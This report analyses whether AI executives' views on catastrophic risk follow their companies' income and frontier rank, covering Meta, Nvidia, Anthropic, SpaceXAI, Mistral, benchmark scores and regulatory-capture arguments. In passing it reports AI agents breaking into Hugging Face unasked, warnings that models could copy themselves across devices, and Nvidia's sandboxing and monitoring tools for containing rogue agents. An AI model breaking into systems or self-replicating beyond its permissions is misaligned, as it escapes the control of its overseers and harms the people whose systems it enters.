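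These incentives work best against small, visible failures. A company loses customers if its agent books the wrong flight, and gets sued if the agent empties a bank account. But customers can't punish a company after a catastrophe that kills them, and a court can't collect more than the company owns. A bolder version of the argument, in the August essay, is that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, alignment with their interests will have been solved. If those users were satisfied, that would show that agents behave well in ordinary use, but they would be just as satisfied with an agent that behaved well only until it had the power to do otherwise.

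PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's 6,542-word essay never mentions advertising. This leaves a gap in his argument. He defines alignment as helping each person achieve their own goals, not Meta's, but a shopper's AI agent will sooner or later have to deal with a company that pays Meta to change the shopper's mind. The omission doesn't show that Zuckerberg was insincere, since people often don't mention their income when they write about their philosophy.

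Google is a good test of the advertising explanation because it too gets most of its money from advertisers. When CBS asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the downsides of AI in April 2023, he said humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. The programme's voice-over linked this to disinformation and fake images, so he may have meant something milder than extinction. In May, Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, explicitly called AI an existential risk, which he defined as "many, many, many, many people harmed or ...", though he stressed deliberate misuse over loss of control. Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's slowdown.

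The difference between the two companies may owe more to a condition DeepMind's founders set in the early 2010s than to the companies' customers. The founders, including Hassabis, refused to sell their lab unless the buyer guaranteed an independent ethics board. According to Metz, Zuckerberg balked at this. Google bought the lab in 2014, and with it some of the people in the industry who worried most about advanced AI. The difference therefore looks like a result of selection, since advertising would have paid for DeepMind's research at either company, and the worried founders went where the owner accepted their terms.

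Google is an imperfect comparison, though, because its leaders also have reasons to care about AI that are unrelated to advertising. The company rents out computing power, sells access to its own models and owns part of Anthropic.

### The company that supplies all the racers

Nvidia earns money from nearly every developer's attempt to beat the others, whichever lab wins. Its position on a safety proposal should therefore depend on whether the proposal would slow one customer or all of them.

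If five labs each spent $40 billion a year on chips and one paused for six months to fix a safety problem, Nvidia would lose at most $20 billion in orders. It would probably lose less, because rivals that took over the lab's customers would need more chips. If all five paused together, Nvidia would lose up to $100 billion. Real labs would keep buying some chips to serve existing customers, but a joint pause would still cost Nvidia more than a pause by one lab.

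Huang's statements follow this division closely. Dina presents Huang's "0% chance" as a retreat from the milder advice about pausing that he gave weeks earlier. Huang had also declined to echo Trump when Trump phoned him on stage at a technology conference and called the fear of AI a hoax.

Huang probably did not retreat. In July he had already told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026). In mid-September, days before the CBS excerpt appeared, he told a Salesforce conference that a company with an unsafe product should pause, but that others should "run as fast as they can". In the full CBS interview he said that the industry should not go "faster than we should". These statements are all consistent with one position, that a lab with a safety problem should pause its own work but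 nobody should halt the whole industry.

A few days later he seemed to go much further when he said on Ezra Klein's podcast that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). A shutdown would be disastrous for Nvidia, but Huang was almost certainly daring the labs to admit that they had lost control, and he did not expect them to. He had called the fears a "distraction" in the same interview.

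At the end of September Nvidia began selling its own defence against rogue agents, the Open Agent Safety Platform. One part, OpenShell, confines an agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Another, Sentry, runs on Nvidia processors, monitors what the agent does and can cut it off within milliseconds. An Nvidia vice-president said the platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, the attack that had alarmed Amodei. As Hong points out, developing AI at full speed helps Nvidia sell chips, but so would a shift to defending against rogue agents.

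So Huang can admit that AI is dangerous without hurting Nvidia's interests, as long as more engineering and more hardware can fix the dangers. He calls safety "paramount" and treats it as an engineering problem, but he dismisses the one kind of danger that people propose to address by buying fewer chips. Of the companies considered here, Nvidia is the one whose business most closely matches its leader's views.

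The debate over export controls is a separate sign that interests affect what executives say. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and Huang said in 2025 that American restrictions on those sales had been a failure. Meta buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, and Zuckerberg praised the restrictions as successful in the August essay. Both men oppose a coordinated slowdown, but they disagree about the controls, as would be expected from their companies' interests. These are positions on policy, however, and an executive can adjust them to suit the company without changing his beliefs about extinction.

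Huang's main policy argument deserves an answer whatever his motives. At a G20 event in September, he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compared AI to cars, which became safer as they developed. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2016, when he said nobody would have built a plane if people had insisted on flight safety first. Both comparisons work well for accidents that leave most people alive to learn from them, as when investigators studied the wreckage of early planes and the next ones were better. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that wiped out humanity, so anyone who relies on this argument needs a separate reason to think the first failures will be small. Huang could say that AI's failures have been small so far.

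A simpler explanation for his confidence is that he has long regarded AI as ordinary computing. In a 2023 New Yorker profile, which Lovely quotes, he said he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. "I know how it works, so there's nothing there," he said. Thirty years of building processors may well have led him to that view, but knowing how a chip multiplies numbers isn't enough to predict what a trained model will do with them. Nvidia was already making a great deal of money from AI by then, so we can't infer from these remarks what he would have thought without that income.

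The profile also quotes Huang telling an audience that AI should never learn without "a human in the loop", as Lovely's extract shows. By 2026 labs had handed AI a growing share of the work of building new models, which at least brought them closer to breaking that condition. If Huang had been following it strictly, we might expect him to show more worry, but his public statements gave no sign of it.

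### What business customers want to hear

A bank that buys an AI system wants to know whether the system will invent an interest rate, leak a customer's records or stop working. The bank can do nothing about the risk of human extinction, and a salesperson who raises it doesn't answer those questions. Companies that sell to businesses therefore have a reason to talk about practical risks, especially the ones their own product handles well.

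The rules that could hurt these companies also mostly cover practical matters, such as liability for errors in lending or hiring. Limits on frontier training threaten these companies much less, unless they build frontier models themselves. On this reasoning, selling to businesses gives executives a motive to stay quiet about catastrophe, but hardly any motive to deny it.

Aidan Gomez fits this pattern fairly well. He runs Cohere, a Canadian company that installs language models on its clients' own systems, and he co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most such models. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that long-term threats from AI deserved study, but that in public policy they distracted from more immediate harms, such as bots spreading misinformation. This is a claim about lawmakers' priorities, and someone could accept it and still think extinction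 fairly likely in the long run.

Gomez's views may also have shaped his business, rather than the reverse. Someone who expected superintelligence in five years would probably not spend those years helping banks search their documents. He has also seen up close that these systems usually fail in ordinary ways, which would lead many people to worry about ordinary failures first.

Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, has publicly played down the risk. In 2018, while he was chief executive, he said the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped and nothing to worry about. By December 2023, when he was chairman but no longer chief executive, he said only that AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Amazon rents computing power to businesses and AI developers, so, like Nvidia, it could lose orders if AI development slowed. But it has also invested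 billions of dollars in Anthropic, whose chief executive warns of catastrophe more insistently than almost any of his competitors. Amazon's leaders evidently did not think such warnings made a company a bad investment, whatever they themselves believe about the risk.

Microsoft's leaders profit from the same sales but have expressed different views on catastrophic risk. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and proposed starting with uses in which people were unquestionably in charge. But four months later he said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had just signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who joined Microsoft in 2024 to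 run its consumer AI, has written a book about containing the technology, and said in 2025 that the company would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control.

Nadella had a more specific financial reason to play down one part of the argument. Under Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, as the New York Times described it in 2024, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's board could decide when that had happened. Announcing AGI early would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. In February 2025 Nadella dismissed such announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His remark suited Microsoft, but it was also sensible, because a company shouldn't decide for itself whether it has built AGI if it profits from saying yes.

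Anthropic is the strongest evidence against the idea that selling to businesses makes executives doubt catastrophe. Most of its revenue comes from business customers, yet Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown to an audience full of them at the Salesforce conference. He compared AI developers to car makers, who should check their own vehicles after a competitor's accident.

He also said that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of its possible value. If that's right, Anthropic could keep selling more of its existing models for years while its customers learned what to do with them. A slowdown would then threaten a seller of finished models less than a seller of the chips that train new ones. Amodei's warnings therefore put less of Anthropic's revenue at risk than they seem to, but the original explanation still fails. If the same kind of business can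 suit both Gomez's doubts and Amodei's warnings, it explains very little about why either man holds his view.

### Investors with many small bets

Venture investors put money into dozens of young companies and expect most of them to fail. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 50 AI startups, hoping that one will eventually be worth $1 billion. A rule that costs every developer $3 million a year would take 0.03 percent of a large lab's $10 billion in annual sales, but 30 percent of a startup's $10 million in the first year. That might bankrupt the one company whose success would have covered the fund's losses on the others.

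Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, as some have. An investor might still object, because a successful startup is expected to become large, and because many startups build on open weights published by larger developers. The investor can lose at most $10 million per company, however much damage the company does to other people.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, is among the most outspoken skeptics. His 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", because AI is not alive and evolution has not given it a drive to survive. The argument fails if AI can do harm without being alive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something nobody had asked for without needing a survival instinct. His firm led a large investment in Mistral later that year. It had also bought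 shares in OpenAI, so its holdings did not all depend on open weights.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of OpenAI's first outside investors, took the opposite view of open weights. In March 2024 he publicly asked Andreessen whether he would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Each man was defending the approach that would help a company he had invested in. But venture investors tend to back companies whose plans they already believe in, so each could have held his view before he invested.

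## Are companies behind the frontier more skeptical?

In late 2026 the best models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and leaders at all three companies warned of catastrophe. Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral has much weaker models, scoffs at the idea. How far a company's best model trails the frontier might therefore explain differences in executives' views that its source of income can't, such as the one between Google and Meta.

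### Who loses from a slowdown?

Suppose the leading lab's best model scores 60 on some test and improves by 10 points a year, while a rival's scores 45 and improves by 20. The rival catches up in 18 months. If a law limits everyone to 10 points a year, the rival stays 15 points behind. But a law that bans models that score above 65 would help the rival, because the leader would have to stop after six months and the rival would catch up six months later.

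A company in second place should therefore strongly oppose a limit on how fast AI advances and somewhat favor a cap on how capable it becomes. VandeHei and Allen describe proposals close to each that labs made in November 2026. Amodei wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which is closer to a speed limit. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold, which is closer to a cap. If Zuckerberg objects to a slowdown because of Meta's rank, he should dislike Amodei's plan more than OpenAI's.

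A company behind the frontier gains most if only the leaders slow down. Zuckerberg came close to recommending this in a September post, because he left each lab to choose its own pace. In a passage that Barmann quotes, he also urged labs to commit "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" and not to race towards AI that improves itself. This advice could still be good, although Meta would find it easier to follow than Anthropic would because Meta already has billions of people to serve.

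Mensch's skepticism is more sweeping than Zuckerberg's, the opposite of what we would expect if it came from fear of a slowdown. Zuckerberg's company is close enough to the frontier to hope to win soon. A company very far behind, like Mistral, has less at stake, since a rule for the most capable models might not affect it for a long time. Mistral does depend on open weights, but because of how it makes money rather than its rank.

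### Do weaker models give their developers less reason to worry?

Executives at trailing companies may also doubt the danger because they have seen less of it. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though it needs an impractical amount of computing power. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely. A developer whose best model is a year behind might not have seen such capabilities in its own tests, and its chief executive could honestly report that its models seemed harmless.

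We can distinguish this explanation from a commercial motive when the whole industry improves. If every lab's models become more capable and Meta stays in fourth place, its commercial position hasn't changed, but its staff see more alarming behaviour. Zuckerberg took the danger of a dominant superintelligence more seriously in August 2026 than in 2016, although Meta spent much of the time between trying to catch up. New evidence explains that change better than Meta's rank does.

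However, trailing developers soon see what the leaders have seen. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored just below 61 on an index where the best model scored 63, according to *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Executives can also read what other labs publish. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in October that AI models could begin to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and televisions "within months". An executive who attributes such a warning to marketing has the evidence and has chosen to discount it, perhaps for good reasons.

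### Fourteen leaders compared

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on October 27. The index combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Evaluations with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, so it is harder for developers to train their models on the test.

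The table shows how many points each company is behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra gained 5 points on its predecessor's 57 in mid-November, reaching 62, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's distance is a range based on two models. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder a score of 44, and the stronger Muse Wonder Full can't have scored above 50, the score of the sixth-placed model in October. Mistral's score of 25 comes from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written French news summary.

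The labels in the last column are this report's coding, not the executives' descriptions of themselves. A question mark means a reasonable person could choose the other label.

| Leader | Main source of income | Points behind GPT-6.2 Astra | Latest dated statement on catastrophe | Coordinated slowdown | Coded view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI models, mostly for businesses | Ahead | A misaligned swarm could take over the internet (September 2026) | Supports | Concerned |
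| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI models and subscriptions | 0 | Even aligned AI may be beyond our control (November 2026) | Supports | Concerned |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Advertising | 2 | Humans must always control AI (November 2026) | Backs the direction | Concerned |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Advertising | 2 | The underlying risk is fairly high, but humanity will respond (June 2025) | Unknown | Concerned? |
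| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Satellite internet and rockets | Unknown | About a 20 percent chance of annihilation (February 2025) | Backs the direction | Concerned |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Advertising | 12 to 18 | Fears a single dominant superintelligence, but is surprised by talk of doom (August 2026) | Opposes | Skeptic? |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Business software and cloud | Unknown | "Not at all worried" about human-level AI (June 2023) | Unknown | Skeptic? |
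| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | Business software and cloud | Unknown | Microsoft would stop work on AI that threatened to escape control (2025) | Unknown, but wants regulation | Concerned |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | Retail and cloud | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chips | Unknown | A "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 (September 2026) | Opposes | Skeptic |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | AI models, mostly for businesses | 37 | Talk of human-level AI is about "creating God" (April 2024) | Unknown | Skeptic |
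| Aidan Gomez, Cohere | AI models for businesses | Unknown | Long-term threats distract policymakers (October 2023) | Unknown | Skeptic |
| Yann LeCun, start-up founder | Investors' money | Unknown | Fear of AI soon endangering people is nonsense (October 2024) | Unknown | Skeptic |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AI models and subscriptions | 16 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* identifies him as one of the loudest voices accusing AI companies of spreading fear to capture regulators. Jassy's April 2024 letter to shareholders praised the benefits of AI but did not mention extinction, so his view is unknown. Apple's Tim Cook avoided an interviewer's question about extinction in 2023 and called for regulation.

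The table may make trailing companies look more skeptical than they are, because it includes a company that ridicules the idea of catastrophe but leaves out one that says nothing about it. Several of the statements are also years old, and the people who made them may have changed their minds.

### How often do rank and income match the view?

Seven of the leaders have both a known view and a rank, if we use SpaceXAI's position in August, when its Grok 4.6 model was two points behind the best. Suppose we count companies within 10 points of GPT-6.2 Astra as close to the frontier, and predict that their leaders are concerned and the other leaders are skeptics. This prediction is right for all seven, and any limit from 2 to 11 points gives the same result.

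To predict the seven leaders' views from their companies' sources of income, we can group them by what their companies mainly sell and guess the most common view in each group. This guess is right for five of them. It is wrong for Zuckerberg and Mensch because the other leaders in their groups are concerned: the two others whose companies mainly sell advertising, and Amodei and Altman, whose companies sell models as Mensch's does.

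Nadella, Suleyman, Huang, Gomez and LeCun also have known views but no score in the table. If we treat all their companies as behind the frontier, rank matches the view of 11 of the 12 leaders, all but Suleyman. Income matches the view of 8, and even that overstates the fit, because Musk, Huang and LeCun are each alone in their income group, so a guess based on the group can't be wrong. But "behind" is an odd description of Nvidia, which sells chips to all the competitors, and of Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models as well as its own.

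Rank's apparently large lead over income depends on two doubtful codings. We could fairly code Zuckerberg as concerned after his August essay, in which case rank matches 10 leaders and income matches 9. The rank of Musk's company, SpaceXAI, is also doubtful because its August score comes from an older version of the index. If we also code SpaceXAI as trailing, rank and income match 9 leaders each.

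Some models' scores depend heavily on the version of the index. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 before version 5, behind open models from four Chinese developers. On version 5 it scored 25. Le Fil IA reports that a dozen models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The developers of the dozen models may have tuned them to the public tests, or the new tasks may be harder for those models.

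Ranking models by user preference produces yet another order. On Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the week of November 16 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But users could prefer a model that is neither the most capable nor the most dangerous.

### Why so few cases can't prove a cause

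The seven leaders with ranks work for six companies, because Hassabis and Pichai are both at Google. The two companies with skeptical leaders, Meta and Mistral, are also the two that trail. If views had nothing to do with rank, this match would still occur one time in 15, because there are 15 ways to choose two companies out of six. If SpaceXAI trails too, chance alone would put both skeptics among the three trailing companies one time in five. If Zuckerberg is also concerned rather than skeptical, Mensch would be the only skeptic, and chance would put him among the three trailing companies half the time.

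Those odds assume that each leader made up his mind independently, which is false. Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind together, and Pichai runs the company that owns it. Musk and Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, where Amodei worked before he left to start Anthropic. All six leaders coded as concerned therefore have close ties to DeepMind or OpenAI. Among the skeptics, LeCun worked for Zuckerberg for years and was at the dinner where Zuckerberg tried to talk Musk out of his fears. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours, so his agreement is hardly a separate observation.

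Executives' views on risk could also affect how close their companies are to the frontier. People who thought early that AI might become dangerously powerful had a good reason to start building it before others took the idea seriously, and an early start helps a lab reach the frontier. Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed.

### Musk's signature and his new lab

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked every lab for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Musk signed the letter, but Nevada filings show that he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, on March 9, about two weeks before it was published. He announced xAI in July, and it released its first Grok model in November.

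Musk and Altman each took the position on the letter that suited his company. The letter asked for a limit on the capability of new models, and Musk's company, which had no model yet, was in no danger of reaching it. If the labs had agreed, OpenAI would have had to pause while Musk hired researchers and bought chips. Altman, whose company would have reached the limit first, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

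Musk was already warning about AI at the dinner with Zuckerberg in 2014, when he had no lab to protect. In Cade Metz's account, which Lovely quotes, Musk insisted, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," but the other guests couldn't tell whether he meant it or was posturing with some other aim. His early warnings make it more likely that those in 2023 were sincere rather than a trick to help xAI, though he could have believed in the danger and also seen that a pause would help him.

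Musk's company, SpaceXAI, later caught up. Its Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3 and came within two points of the top in August 2026. The next month Musk backed the direction of Amodei's slowdown, as he had backed limits when his company was further behind. Self-interest could still explain both positions if he wanted a cap on AI development while he was behind and a slower pace once he was near the front. That explanation fits the facts, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted it beforehand.

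Neither endorsement seems to have slowed his work. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported the launch of the next Grok model on September 21, nine days after Amodei's essay. The company had presumably finished most of the work on it by then, and a plan to pace the whole industry doesn't oblige one lab to stop alone.

### Leaders who share a company but not a view

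Facts about Microsoft alone can't explain why Nadella and Suleyman have expressed different views, because both work there and the company's source of income and distance from the frontier are the same for both. Suleyman told Axios around the start of December 2026 that "there is no path forward without regulation". Nadella was untroubled in 2023 and probably would not have said that then.

Their statements are more than two years apart, however, and Nadella might sound more like Suleyman if asked now. Their jobs also differ, since Suleyman is in charge of AI, while Nadella has to reassure the whole company's shareholders and customers. Obsolete points out that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk three years after giving up his last formal role at the company.

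The table also can't show whether executives object to the risk. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly thinks AI could kill everyone and doesn't much mind. According to Lovely's sources, he has privately dismissed efforts to prevent this as "speciesist" and called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution. Page would count as concerned if we asked only how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, but he would not be Amodei's ally. Lovely found no public statement on the subject from Google's other founder, Sergey Brin.

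### What happened when Meta caught up?

Meta offers a better test than comparing different executives, because its rank changed while its chief executive stayed the same. At the start of July 2026, Zuckerberg told employees that AI agent development had "not accelerated in the way we expected", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast* (Wheatley, 2026). On October 12 the company launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier.

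The scores at the time supported him. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the version of the index then in use, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown because Meta was behind, his opposition should have softened once Meta had nearly caught up, but he rejected a coordinated slowdown again in the same interview.

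This is weak evidence against the idea that Meta's rank drives his position. He gave the interview in the week of the launch, and one good week is unlikely to change anyone's view of human extinction. Two weeks later, version 5 of the index put Meta well behind again, and whether Meta ever reached the frontier depends on which test we believe.

Another problem with the timing is that Meta may have reached the frontier before Zuckerberg first rejected the slowdown. On September 2 a preview version of its Muse Spark 1.3 model scored 62 and ranked third, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Ten days later Altman, whose company had no model above Meta's in that ranking, agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. Zuckerberg rejected a slowdown three days after that. If we had drawn up the table on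 September 2, Meta would have counted as close to the frontier and Zuckerberg as an exception to the pattern. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, and OpenAI may well have been further ahead than its released models suggested.

How fast a company is improving may affect its view of a slowdown more than its rank does. In the example at the start, the pursuer that improves by 20 points a year doesn't want a limit of 10 on the day it draws level, because it expects to take the lead. Meta seemed to be in this position in October. One veteran entrepreneur told Forlini that it had caught up "like overnight", and its Muse assistant had gone to the top of Apple's App Store the month before. Meta was planning to spend up to $145 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and was selling subscriptions of $20 and $100 a month to help justify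 the cost. If Meta's faster improvement explains Zuckerberg's opposition, he should become more open to a slowdown once Meta leads and its rivals start to gain on it.

Meta's progress did make Zuckerberg's refusal more important to everyone else. The leading companies can slow down without being overtaken, at least for a while, if the company that refuses to join them is far behind. Forlini compares a coordinated slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because a company that continues at full speed forces the others to speed up or be overtaken. Zuckerberg said much the same thing in October as in September, but by October Anthropic and OpenAI had more reason to fear that Meta would pass them if they slowed down without it.

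## How could warnings of catastrophe benefit the companies that give them?

Warning about one's own product drives away customers and invites regulation, so critics who call the AI labs' warnings self-serving need to name a benefit that outweighs these drawbacks. They have suggested publicity, less attention to the harm AI already does, relief from antitrust law, and rules that hurt competitors more than they hurt the leading labs. Amodei himself has said that a reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire.

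### Does fear sell AI?

One argument is that warnings of catastrophe work as publicity, because AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a company's office work. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) summarises this argument fairly in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* before rejecting it. David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker made a narrower version in 2023, writing that OpenAI's claim that it is dangerous to publish powerful models "reasserts the power of their models" (quoted by a reader of Obsolete).

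In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories, because it feared misuse. The decision probably brought the company far more press than the model alone would have.

By 2026 the labs had much less need for warnings of catastrophe to attract customers and investors. Customers can try a model themselves, and a bank learns little about whether Claude can reconcile its accounts from a warning that a swarm of agents might seize the internet. Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete in December 2024 that if AI companies had ever relied on fear to attract investors, they no longer had to.

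Investors seemed to like Amodei's second essay. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter about AI, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on November 30, after the company said it would delay training its next model. But Anthropic also disclosed Claude's attack on new encryption standards that day, which was a more direct sign of what its models can do. The shares were already volatile and had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before.

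### Are the warnings a distraction?

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI executives of talking about future dangers to draw attention away from present harms. He compares them with the cigarette executives who decided in December 1953 to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research.

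His main evidence is the timing. In spring 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its words in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

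The EU's AI Act became stricter for frontier labs in the meantime. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no special duties for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, but the version adopted in 2024 does, with further duties for models that pose a systemic risk. The order of events suggests that the labs may have been trying to escape the Act by talking about extinction, but if so, they partly failed.

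In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction theory on more than 10,000 members of the public. Reading about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so a committee that spends a month on rogue superintelligence may have less time for deepfakes.

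Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always minimised the real catastrophes it had to explain, to show how unusual the AI companies' approach is. This is also a reason to doubt his theory, because other industries have spent decades trying to avoid regulation and none of them seems to have thought it worth trying to do so by warning of catastrophe.

### Hiring people who worry

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in it. Amodei presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, but being known for such practices also helps Anthropic hire.

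That advantage could be worth a lot of money. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which criticises Amodei's September essay, mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year, and says that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight or nine figures. If a good reputation persuaded 200 people to accept $500,000 a year less than they could get elsewhere, the company would save $100 million a year.

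Amodei's recruits may be flattering him a little when they praise Anthropic's practices. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at the company have a reason to offer such praise, which could mislead rivals about how much those practices matter.

Pretending to worry would be a risky way to hire such people, because they are the employees most likely to notice and say so. Alexander gives the example of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

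### Permission to cooperate

Huang claimed in September that the labs wanted relief from existing laws. Sacks made a similar accusation in a Bloomberg interview, which the Chinese news site Ifeng covered in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). He said companies had a basic obligation to make their products safe and should not ask for exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return. He said it felt as if they were bargaining with the government. He wanted the labs to slow down by themselves if they had to. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred to rely on product liability to discipline them.

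Amodei asked for protection from antitrust law. *The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down* (Parekh, 2026) describes the request as a safe harbour for labs that choose to coordinate the pace of their work. Competitors normally break the law if they agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement to improve models more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit production.

Regulators have good reason to be wary of such requests. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology as a way to delay installing it. The companies settled without a trial. AI labs that made a pact could likewise use their safety talks to agree on prices or put off expensive safeguards.

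However, it's hard to see how several labs could arrange a slowdown without some legal protection. The plan in the November essay would also make that protection much less important, because a company that waits 90 days to comply with a statute isn't colluding. Amodei wrote that regulation "should not weaken" liability and that a company should remain liable even if it had followed every safety rule, so his November plan would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits.

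### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most popular accusation, according to Alexander, is that the labs want rules that keep out their competitors. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who now runs a fund for AI startups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies didn't want to compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Two years later Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

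Sacks made a similar argument on a podcast in July 2026, saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, he was objecting to claims that Chinese developers had built their open models with stolen intellectual property. If those claims scared American startups away from the models, the startups would lose a free foundation for their own products. Ng and Sacks have both invested in startups, so they too have an interest in the rules they are arguing about.

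George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of a million customers $10 and brings five companies $2 million each. The companies will hire lobbyists to get the rule passed, but few customers will write a letter to save $10. Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and stricter where trucks competed with railways for short journeys.

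Stigler's theory works best when the losers are too scattered to fight back. It fits Amodei's plan less well, because the plan's opponents include Nvidia and a co-chair of the president's science and technology council.

A company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in their 1983 article *Raising Rivals' Costs*. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on every mine. The large mines used more machinery and needed fewer miners per tonne, so they could afford the wages more easily.

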